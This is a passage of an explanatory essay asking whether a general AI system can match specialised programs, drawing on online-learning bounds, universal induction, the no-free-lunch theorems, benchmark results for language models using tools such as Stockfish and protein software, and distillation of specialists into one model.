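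The guarantee holds for any losses that stay within fixed limits, wherever they come from. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) adds that no algorithm can make the worst-case regret grow more slowly with T and N.

Hedge is guaranteed to come close only to the *single* best expert over the whole sequence, so this result does not prove that a general system can match any set of specialists. If the legal and medical programs are tested on 5,000 questions from each field, either program, used throughout, scores 57.5 per cent, the average of 95 and 20. Hedge guarantees an expected score within about 0.6 percentage points of this, which is far below the general program's 80 per cent. Running Hedge separately on each field raises the guarantee to about 94 per cent, but somebody or something must first sort the questions by field, which is the selector's job.

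Hedge also requires the loss of every expert in each round, including those it did not choose. One can easily check every weather forecast the next morning, but if each expert is a program that takes an hour to run, running them all takes a lot of computation. When only the chosen expert's loss is available, the system can use a variant called Exp3, for which *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) gives a bound of the order of √(TN ln N). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 8,300 in the example with 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds. The total loss cannot exceed 10,000 anyway, so the guarantee is almost useless until there are many more rounds.

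### Learners that contain every method

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff took the idea of weighting experts to its limit by including every predictor that a computer could run. His mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

Here x is a sequence of observations, ν is one of the predictors, and ν(x) is the probability that it assigns to x. K(ν) is again the length in bits of the shortest program, so simple predictors receive more weight. Since no term in the sum is negative, the total is at least as large as any one term:

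ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

For example, if a predictor has a 10-bit program and assigns x a probability of 1/4, the mixture assigns x at least 1/4,096. This is easier to interpret on a logarithmic scale. The quantity −log₂ of a probability is the number of bits that an ideal compression program would need to record the sequence, so a good predictor yields a low number. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

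−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν).

The mixture therefore needs at most K(ν) more bits than the specialised predictor ν, however long the sequence is. In the example, the mixture needs at most 12 bits, compared with 2 for the specialised predictor.

The mixture may take a very long time to match a complicated specialist. Suppose ν is an excellent weather predictor whose shortest program is a million bits long. Over a billion observations, the mixture's average loss exceeds ν's by at most a thousandth of a bit per observation, so it predicts almost as well as ν. Over 10,000 observations, the limit is 100 bits per observation. If the observations are answers to yes-or-no questions, a predictor that always gives each answer a probability of one half loses only one bit per observation, so the inequality guarantees nothing useful at this stage.

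Nobody can compute the mixture exactly, and it only makes predictions. Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is a universal method that could be run, and it solves problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, multiplying the proposed factors of a large number shows whether they are right. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of length l a share 2^(−l) of the computer's time, and checks every answer. It needs no selector, because the check identifies the right answer whichever program produced it.

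Levin search takes at most 2^l times as long as any program of length l bits that solves the problem, including the time for checking the answer. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but it is enormous for any program of realistic length. If a 20-bit program would find and check the answer in one second, Levin search could take 12 days. For a 40-bit program, it could take about 35,000 years, and useful programs are usually thousands or millions of bits long.

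Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to replace this multiplying factor with 5. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of a problem and divides the computer's time among three processes:

- One process, with 10 per cent of the time, goes through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some program meets the specification within some time limit.
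- Another, also with 10 per cent, works out these time limits for the case at hand, to find which of the proven programs is fastest.
- The last, with 80 per cent, runs the fastest program found so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time until the program finishes.

The factor of 5 comes from the last process. By the time a run is long enough for the program to finish, the process may have taken up to four times as many steps as the program needs. It also gets only four fifths of the computer's time, so the total time may be up to 4 / 0.8 = 5 times what the program needs.

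Hutter's example is multiplying large square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The standard method for two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. If an even faster method exists, along with a proof of its correctness and speed, then Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method for large enough matrices, even if nobody has found the method or the proof.

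The drawback is the time needed to find the proof, which Hutter's bound includes as an added constant. For a proof l bits long, this constant is proportional to 2^(l+1). If the proof takes 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of ordinary text, the constant has more than 300 digits. Hutter describes the bounds on his constants as "tremendous". *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* remarks that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe. It illustrates why constant factors matter with the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race, who may be only a constant factor slower than the winner.

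Hutter's theorem also covers fewer tasks than his paper's title might suggest. He writes that it does not help at all with poorly specified problems, and much of what an AGI would have to do, such as writing a tactful letter, is poorly specified. Chess has exact rules, so perfect play can be specified, but Stockfish would not qualify as a solution because nobody has proved that it plays perfectly. The best specialised programs often work very well without any proof that they do.

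### What AIXI's optimality means

AIXI, the agent with the highest theoretical score on Legg and Hutter's measure, extends Solomonoff's mixture from prediction to action. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and revises the weights as observations come in. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over its planning period. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent obtains a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with the same initial weights, but that AIXI does not obtain the highest reward in every one.

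A small example shows how a simpler agent can beat an optimal learner. A prize lies behind one of two doors, the same door every day. A program that always opens the left door wins every day if the prize is on the left, and never if it is on the right. A learner that starts with no information has to guess on the first day. If it guesses wrong, it loses that day but wins every day after. On average the learner does far better. But when the prize is on the left, the learner can at best tie with the program that always goes left, and it falls one win behind if it tries the right door first.

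Genewein and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks. A method more specialised than AIXI, such as a large transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) trained in the usual way, may do better on a particular benchmark or set of benchmarks. As the set of tasks broadens towards the full range in Legg and Hutter's measure, AIXI is guaranteed to outperform the specialised method eventually, provided it has all the same training data. They also insist that AIXI be compared with a neural network's design and training procedure, because AIXI is a method of learning. An already trained model has an advantage unless AIXI has seen the same data.

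So even AIXI, the most general agent that theorists have defined, is not guaranteed to match every specialist at the specialist's own task. Generality alone can hardly guarantee this for an AGI, which is much less capable than AIXI.

AIXI also cannot be built, because no computer can carry out the calculations that define it. Hutter devised a restricted version that is superior to any other agent limited to time t and space l, but its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. When l is only 100, 2^l is already about 10^30. Genewein and colleagues say that such brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. More sophisticated approximations exist, but Genewein and colleagues judge that modern AI has owed little to this theory. They also acknowledge that the choice of programming language for measuring complexity may matter in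 practice, although theorists often ignore it because it changes a program's length by only a constant.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

All these guarantees seem to conflict with well-known results that David Wolpert began to publish in the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) summarises them as showing that, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases they haven't seen before.

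One can check a small version by hand. There are eight sequences of three binary digits: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. A program sees the first two digits and has to predict the third. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and "switch to the other digit" is right for the remaining four. Any other rule also gets four out of eight, because each pair of first digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another.

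Yampolskiy claims that an AI agent would escape these theorems, since it can contain many algorithms and choose among them. We can test this in the miniature version with an agent that contains both rules and chooses between them by their record. If the second digit repeated the first, the agent uses "repeat", and otherwise it uses "switch". It is right for 000, 010, 101 and 111, again four out of eight.

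Wolpert explains why this must happen. He imagines a scientist who has a fixed list of favourite learning algorithms, tests them on part of the data, and uses the one with the lowest error. With the list and the method of choosing fixed, the whole procedure turns data into predictions, so it is itself a learning algorithm and the theorems apply to it. A second scientist uses the algorithm with the *highest* error. Over all possible problems, the sizes of this scientist's wins add up to the same total as those of the sensible one. In the miniature version, an agent that always uses the rule with the worse record is right for exactly the four sequences that the sensible agent gets wrong.

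Yampolskiy's claim is therefore false as he states it. The force of the theorems is instead limited by the fact that the problems people care about are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Suppose steady and alternating sequences are three times as common as the others, so that 000, 111, 010 and 101 each have a probability of 3/16 and the other four 1/16 each. Choosing among algorithms is then an advantage, because the agent that chooses by past record is now right 75 per cent of the time, while "repeat" and "switch" on their own are each still right only half the time.

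Yampolskiy's paper contains the material for this better argument. It quotes Chollet's remark that the tasks relevant to our universe are not uniformly distributed, and cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and others that attributes the success of neural networks partly to the laws of physics favouring certain exceptionally simple patterns. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) likewise notes that "free lunches" become possible when problems have more structure.

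An uneven distribution could also favour the perverse agent. If the other four sequences were the common ones, the perverse agent would be right 75 per cent of the time and the sensible one only 25 per cent. Wolpert stresses that an algorithm does well only if it suits the actual distribution of problems, and that merely showing the distribution is not uniform gives no reason to prefer any algorithm. Solomonoff's approach supplies such a reason by assuming that simple patterns are more likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this assumption as a way to make general learning possible without specifying in advance which kind of structure the world has. Most scientists would accept some assumption of this sort, but mathematics alone cannot establish it because it is about the world.

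### Why Hedge's guarantee survives

Hedge's guarantee, by contrast, holds for every sequence of losses. It is still consistent with the theorems because it only limits Hedge's regret, which is measured against the expert that turns out to be best. Suppose 1,000 experts each predict 10,000 fair coin tosses. On average, each expert is right 5,000 times, and so is Hedge, as the theorems require. If the experts' guesses are unrelated, the luckiest expert will typically be right about 5,160 times. Hedge's regret is then about 160, which is within the permitted 186.

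Hedge's advantage appears on less typical sequences. Suppose one expert is right 9,000 times on one sequence but only 1,000 times on another, where a different expert is right 9,000 times. Hedge is right at least 8,814 times, on average, on both sequences. It never trails the first expert by more than 186, and it sometimes beats it by more than 7,800. Hedge and the first expert still have the same average over all possible sequences, because Hedge is slightly behind on a very large number of them.

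*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) accepts guarantees of this kind as free lunches. The theorems compare the average performance of algorithms in isolation, but do not determine how two algorithms' successes and failures are correlated across problems. A method that performs nearly as well as the best of its experts exploits these correlations. Yampolskiy's idea is therefore partly right, since an agent that chooses well among algorithms has a protection against large relative losses that a single fixed algorithm lacks.

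The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls choosing among methods by their past success meta-induction, and he thinks this protection goes a long way towards justifying learning from experience. Wolpert disagrees, and part of their dispute is about whether the no-free-lunch theorems depend on an unstated assumption that all possible worlds are equally likely. Wolpert says they don't, because one can prove a similar theorem by averaging over all possible *distributions* of problems. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz replies that this average makes the same kind of assumption, because it treats all distributions as equally likely. Similarly, if you know nothing about how biased a coin is and treat every degree of bias as equally likely, you should still expect heads with a probability of one half. Schurz seems to be right about this, but his point doesn't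 affect Wolpert's proofs, only how much weight one should give to an average over all possibilities when deciding what to do in the actual world.

Schurz concedes that meta-induction has a small regret in the short run, and that its guarantee covers only methods the learner has access to. He applies this limit on access to Wolpert's perverse scientist. In a world where perverse choices succeed, the sensible scientist does badly at first, but could add the perverse scientist's predictions to the list of methods and would in time do equally well. This is guaranteed only if the sensible scientist has access to those predictions.

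## Using existing specialised programs as tools

In most current systems that combine a language model with specialised programs, the language model chooses whether to use a program and which one. To use a program, it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the program and supplies its input. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, then runs the program and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model cannot run anything itself, so a tool call works only if somebody has installed the program and connected it.

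Researchers developed the main elements of this arrangement in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 AI21 Labs described MRKL, a system in which a router sent each question to a language model or to a specialised module such as a calculator. In Toolformer, which researchers at Meta built in early 2023, the language model itself chose when to use a tool. To train it, the researchers had the model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, then trained the model on the text with those calls included. In March 2023 OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program for calculation and factual questions, so that ChatGPT could send it difficult sums instead of guessing the answers.

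### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a student asks a language model whether Black's last move in a chess game, a check with the queen, was a good one. The position comes from *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as chess commentators. After the check, White's king steps aside. Black can then give up a rook for a bishop, again with check, which opens a diagonal between the two queens. White has to deal with the check and loses the queen. A successful tool call has five steps:

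1. The model recognises that a chess engine would judge the move better than it can.
2. It writes a valid request containing the position, in a standard notation, and the move.
3. The harness runs the engine and returns a score, or an error message if the request was faulty.
4. The model checks what the result means and whether it answers the question.
5. The model uses the result in its reply.

A model can fail to benefit from a tool because it doesn't call it. *MolDesignBench* (2026) tested language models on designing molecules with chemistry software. General-purpose commercial models called the software often, but models trained on chemistry, such as Ether0-24B, rarely did and gained little from having it. Their developers had not trained them to use outside tools, and instructions in the prompt were not enough to make up for this.

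Seo, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *VibeProteinBench*, found a similar omission in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which specialised programs can predict from the sequence. In 55.4 per cent of the runs with tools, the model submitted its protein without any check of the structure. (Another language model classified the runs, so the percentage is only as reliable as its judgement.)

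At the second step, the model may write a request that the program cannot read. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) describes a language model that operates Rosetta, a software package for modelling proteins. In some runs, the model got stuck alternating between wrong commands and wrong option names. It had access to only its last two interactions, and the paper suggests giving it more of them or letting it look up the software's documentation.

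A model can also send a valid request about the wrong thing. Every chess move has a position before it and a position after it. If the student asks what the queen attacks now and the model sends the earlier position, the engine correctly analyses the wrong position. Hebbar and colleagues had to give their fact-checking model explicit rules about which position to send. The protein designers in Seo and colleagues' test made comparable mistakes. When asked for a binder, a protein that attaches to a given target, they redesigned the target instead in 12.9 per cent of runs.

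If the request fails, the model has to respond sensibly to the error message. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 6,617 errors that models made when using scientific software. The median model adapted to only 32.9 per cent of the error messages. Models corrected the faulty input in 6.6 per cent of cases and changed strategy in 15.3 per cent. They often repeated the same call. The models were mostly from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

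Even a correct result needs interpretation. Chess engines give scores in hundredths of a pawn, and Hebbar and colleagues convert a score c into an estimated percentage chance of winning:

W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

Suppose a move worsens the score by 300, the equivalent of three pawns. If the position was level, W falls from 50 to about 25, and they class the move as a mistake. If the player was already ahead by 1,000, W falls only from about 97.5 to 93, and they class the move as good. A model that used only the 300-point drop would judge both moves bad. Hebbar and colleagues also found that their fact-checking model sometimes misread a tool's correct output and rejected a true claim.

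In protein design, a tool can return an encouraging result that does not show whether the design works. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked to design a small protein that binds to a target, it ran a structure predictor on the protein alone and obtained a confidence score of 86.2 out of 100. It then submitted the design without testing whether the protein would attach to the target.

Using the result well takes further skill. Hebbar and colleagues give two commentaries on the queen check. Both rightly praise the move, and one explains the rook sacrifice that wins White's queen. The other mentions several real threats but misses the sacrifice, so a student who read it would know the move was good but not the main reason why.

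Small failure rates accumulate over these steps. If each of the five steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole call succeeds about 77 per cent of the time (0.95^5). A task that needs ten such calls succeeds only about 8 per cent of the time. Noticing and correcting errors therefore helps a great deal in long tasks. If the model notices half of its failed calls and retries each of those once, the success rate for ten calls rises to about 22 per cent.

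### The same models with and without tools

Hebbar and colleagues had four leading models explain chess moves to an intermediate player, with and without a set of tools based on Stockfish. The models received only the position and the move. The table shows the percentage of checkable claims that were false, an F1 score for detecting bad moves, and the percentage of human experts' main ideas that the commentary covered. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of the model's criticisms that were right and the percentage of bad moves that it caught.

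| Model | False claims, without → with tools | Detecting bad moves (F1), without → with | Experts' ideas covered, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 12.5 → 97.6 | 44.6 → 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 → 13.4 | 22.2 → 93.0 | 45.3 → 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8 → 7.5 | 22.2 → 50.0 | 58.2 → 60.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 → 14.4 | 23.3 → 64.3 | 30.1 → 57.2 |

GPT-5.4 judged chess moves much more accurately with tools than without them. Of the 265 moves scored for quality, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, only five of them correctly. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad ones. Stockfish also determined which moves counted as bad, so the test measured how faithfully the model passed on the engine's verdicts. Hebbar and colleagues therefore see the gain as evidence that models can use an engine, not that they have become better at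 evaluating chess.

With Stockfish, GPT-5.4 nearly matched the specialist at recognising bad moves, a task it did very poorly alone. This clearly supports the argument that an AGI would have narrow programs' abilities. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had access to the same tools and still missed more than half of the bad moves. Stockfish also helped much less with explanation. GPT-5.4 covered no more of the experts' ideas with it than without it, and no model covered more than 61 per cent.

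The percentages of false claims are less certain than the scores for bad moves, because GPT-5.4, with the same tools, checked the claims. Four experienced amateur players reviewed a sample of 50 claims. They agreed with GPT-5.4's verdicts 69 to 83 per cent of the time and with one another 73 to 91 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 tended to miss errors, so the true error rates may be higher.

Tools helped less with the scientific problems that Shen and colleagues set. They collected 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and tested models on 259 multi-part tasks. A model passed a task only if it got every part right. Tools raised GPT-5's success rate from 32.3 to 41.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's from 22.4 to 35.9 per cent. The average gain across all models was 4.9 percentage points, and a few models did slightly worse with tools.

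The choice of tasks probably favoured tools. Shen and colleagues discarded any task on which four leading models averaged more than 50 per cent, and kept only those with a complete solution that used the tools. The gain from tools might well be smaller on an ordinary mix of scientific questions, many of which a model could answer without them.

With tools, the models solved on average 47.4 per cent of tasks that needed at most three steps, but only 16.4 per cent of those that needed eight or more. Accumulating errors could explain this drop, though longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. Making more tool calls did not help by itself. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B made 16.55 calls per task and solved 23.4 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-5 made 3.41 and solved 41.3 per cent.

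These results do not show whether having so many tools makes it difficult to choose the right one, because a model could load only the tools for one branch of a science, and the success rate combines errors in choosing a tool with errors in using it. A better test would keep the tasks fixed and add irrelevant tools a few at a time.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 11,000 recorded solutions that used scientific tools, including some in which a call failed and a corrected call succeeded. Its success rate rose from 23.4 to 30.1 per cent. Training the same model on tools such as web search and calendars lowered its success rate to 18.5 per cent. This suggests that a model can learn to call scientific software well by practising with scientific tools, and that practice with office software is a poor substitute.

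Tools can introduce errors even when they improve results on average. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), eleven models answered 1,116 scientific questions involving images, with access to web search and, in most cases, a program for running code. Using tools corrected 708 wrong answers but made 250 right answers wrong, about one new error for every three corrections. A system that used tools only when they were likely to help could therefore do considerably better.

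Seo and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on recognising a protein's properties, improving an existing protein and designing a new one. Access to tools raised every model's pass rate on all three tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate rose from 73.8 to 84.8 per cent in recognition and from 11.4 to 23.8 per cent in designing new proteins. This was the best design result of any model, but more than three quarters of its designs still failed.

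Tools also caused some new failures in protein design. The share of the largest Qwen model's answers that were valid protein sequences fell from 99.5 per cent without tools to 63.3 per cent with them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 99.0 to 75.2 per cent. This may be because models sometimes kept calling tools and never gave an answer. When Seo and colleagues stopped telling the models which parts of a protein to change, DeepSeek V3.2 returned nothing in 24 of 60 tasks, and its median number of tool calls rose from 5 to 14.

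BoltzGen and BindCraft, two specialised programs for designing binders, did better on the binder tasks than all the language models Seo and colleagues used as baselines. Their binders were predicted to fold well, and BoltzGen passed 36.7 per cent of the tasks. Neither program attempts the recognition tasks or improves existing proteins, so the language models covered more of protein design. All of these results come from computer predictions, so a design that passed might still fail in a laboratory.

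A general model can sometimes match a specialised program while using much more computation. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* found that GPT-5 with Rosetta performed comparably to ProteinMPNN, a specialised program that chooses amino acids to fit a given shape, though no method was best on every shape. ProteinMPNN needed negligible computation compared with the language model, so a laboratory that needed thousands of such sequences would have good reason to use ProteinMPNN on its own.

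### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In these experiments, the outside program's contribution is usually easy to identify. It is harder to identify in GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score comes from its Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The higher score comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

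The two well-known scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing the harnesses at the same setting makes the effect clearer:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 13.3 per cent on the public puzzles with the official harness, and 38.3 per cent when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.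 OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later confirmed that these settings affect scores.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9 per cent score belongs to an assembled system, whereas the product on sale is a model. TNW admits that its own earlier coverage compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent. Other developers' models also depend on the harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

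The headline draws too sharp a contrast between harness and model. Stockfish plays superb chess with any language model, or with none. The Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, contains no puzzle-solver and could not play without a model. It gives the model a better memory of its own work. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment but scored only 38.3 per cent, although on a different set of puzzles. Astra's near-perfect score therefore needs both a strong model and software that preserves the model's reasoning.

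Whether the Standard harness is fairer depends partly on the comparison being made. People playing these games remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning takes away something human players have. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles with only the notes it chooses to keep, and the common interface lets researchers compare models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

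If one judges the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues propose, a claim about an ability should specify which system has it. "Astra can do this" may be true in one harness and false in another, just as GPT-5.4 can reliably identify bad chess moves only when it has an engine. Published scores often include help from tools. For example, Astra had tools when it scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, in the results the AGI Society lists.

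### A person with a calculator

People can use calculators and chess engines too, so an AGI might not gain any special advantage from them. Two readers argued about this in the comments on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011), a LessWrong post that collected objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. One, faul_sname, expected a human-level AI to be far better than people at mathematics, chess and other tasks where specialised programs already beat them. The other, Logos01, replied that this does not follow.

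Logos01 called it a "deep myth" that AGIs, being software, would automatically have direct connections to databases and other programs. A word processor and a video game can run on the same computer, but the word processor cannot play the game. An AGI might likewise have to use a calculator much as a person does, by entering numbers and reading the result.

The results in *MolDesignBench* support this part of the objection. The chemistry models mostly failed to use the other chemistry software available to them, even though they were software themselves. A developer has to connect a general model to a specialised program, and the model needs the skill to use it.

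Logos01 also called it nearly a tautology that a human-equivalent AGI would be no better than a human at any given function. As faul_sname pointed out, this is true only if "human-equivalent" means roughly equal to people in *every* domain. Under most of the AGI definitions discussed earlier, human level is a minimum, so an AGI could be much better than people at arithmetic.

The replies to the main objection rely on different advantages. Faul_sname conceded that access to specialised programs is not automatic and that people can use the same resources, but argued that people's access is slower and less direct. A person has to turn thoughts into code and code into keystrokes, then read the result from a screen. Similarly, a pocket calculator is a more direct tool than a service that answers questions by post after several weeks, even if both give the same answers.

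A model could plausibly use these tools faster than a person, since software can send a request without typing it. However, none of the experiments above timed a model against a person with the same tools. ARC Prize found that Astra's Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster than its Standard ones, but this does not compare Astra with a person. It also found that Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. That is impressive evidence of efficient learning, but Astra may still have taken longer over each action.

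The case for greater bandwidth, the idea that more information could pass between an AGI and its tools, has less support at present. Language models usually send text to a tool and receive text back. The chess position with the queen check takes about 60 characters, and a person can paste it into an engine as easily as a model can send it. A future AGI might be able to read a program's internal workings directly, but the chess experiment did not involve this. Even with Stockfish's verdicts, GPT-5.4 did not cover more of the ideas behind the moves.

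Developers can already copy software, so once one system can use a chess engine, every copy with the same connection can too. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* itself cites speed and "copyability" as transformative advantages, and even Logos01 thought there might one day be a thousand AGIs for every person. More copies can do more work, but they share the original's faults and do not make any single tool call more accurate.

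An AGI might also write its own connections and tools, and there is recent evidence of this. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, model the rules and search for a solution. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize rightly attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people in its tests had no such tools.

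These were small programs for closed games, and connecting to a hospital's records or a bank's software would also require permission. Still, a system that can program this well can build some connections itself, so Logos01's point about automatic access matters less as general programming ability improves. But a skilled human programmer could write the same tools, so an AGI's advantage would have to come from writing them faster or better, or from running many copies of itself at once.

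## Learning specialised abilities within one general model

A language model that relies on Stockfish to play chess well can no longer do so if the engine is disconnected. If the model learns chess instead, the skill is in its own parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. Learning is the remaining option in step 3 of the argument, and step 4 follows from it only if the model becomes as good as the specialised program. In researchers' comparisons, general models have overtaken specialised ones in competition mathematics and, with some qualifications, in programming, but they are still well behind in chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting.

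### Three ways to train a skill into a model

The simplest way to teach one model many specialised abilities is joint training. Developers mix examples of many tasks into one set of training data, and every example adjusts the same parameters. A language model learns some chess this way because its training text includes records of chess games and articles about them.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher can be any program whose outputs one can record, including a chess engine. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) traces the method to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015, in which the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible answers. If both are language models, the teacher can write solutions for the student to learn from. The drawback is that the student practises continuing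 the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation it has never practised.

On-policy distillation avoids this. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word). If the student gave a token probability p and the teacher would have given it q, the penalty is ln(p/q). When p is 0.6, the penalty is about 0.7 if q is 0.3 and about 4.6 if q is 0.006, so training discourages the token much more strongly in the second case. If q is higher than p, the penalty is negative, and the student becomes more likely to write that token.

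Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no teacher. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, used 16 attempts at each programming problem, with a reward of 1 for a fully correct program and 0 for anything else. A problem teaches the model something only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of this is

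1 − s^16 − (1 − s)^16.

This is almost 100 per cent when s is 1 in 2, about 15 per cent when s is 1 in 100, and 1.6 per cent when s is 1 in 1,000. The method is therefore much better at strengthening a skill the model already has than at creating a new one.

Their results fit this. They tested a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano, on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. With one attempt at each problem, Nano first scored 21.7 per cent of the points, and 30 steps of reinforcement learning alone raised this to 24.9 per cent. Distillation worked far better, raising the score to 46.7 per cent after three passes through 1.2 million solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reinforcement learning then added another 1.8 percentage points. The teacher scored 55.3 per cent. On a different programming test, LiveCodeBench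 Pro, the student scored 71.6 per cent and the teacher 69.5, so the teacher's level is not a strict limit.

Some developers now build general models out of specialised ones. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage trained twelve specialists separately and then distilled them into a single model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same method with seven specialists, each of which scores the general model's answers in its own field during training. These general models do take in the abilities of specialised ones, which is broadly consistent with the argument, but the specialists were also language models. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which combines five specialists in areas such as reading text in images and operating graphical interfaces, notes that all five came from one base model. They share its design and vocabulary, so one can score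 another's answer token by token. Stockfish does not write in tokens, so a network has to learn its skill in some other way.

### Distilling a chess engine

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained to play chess. The researchers took 10 million games between people from the chess site Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained the transformer, which has 270 million parameters, to predict the estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and chooses the one with the highest score. Unlike Stockfish, it does not search through future positions.

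The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, while Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, was at 2713. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points higher should on average take a share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a rating difference of 414, Stockfish should take about 92 per cent of the points against the network. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with Stockfish's 99.8 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can approximate the engine well but that perfect distillation is not yet possible, and they suspect that a larger network alone may not be enough to match Stockfish.

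This network can only score chess moves. The experiment shows that the kind of network behind language models can learn the skill of a search-based chess engine, but not that a general model could have that skill alongside its other abilities. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) comes a little closer by training a chess network with the same design as Meta's Llama language models. The network reached an estimated rating of 2630, so the design of language models is probably not what prevents them from playing well.

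### Sharing one set of parameters

A general model has to use the same parameters for every task. Write θ for the parameters, Lᵢ(θ) for the model's average error on task i, and wᵢ for the share of training that the task receives. Then

min Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(θ) ≥ Σ wᵢ min Lᵢ(θ),

where "min" means the lowest value that any choice of θ can give. The left side is the error of the best single model for all the tasks, and the right side is the combined error of separate specialists with the same design. The single model can at best equal them, and it does so only if one choice of parameters is best for every task. This holds for errors on the training data. On new cases, the single model may do better than the specialists, because what it learns from one task can help with another.

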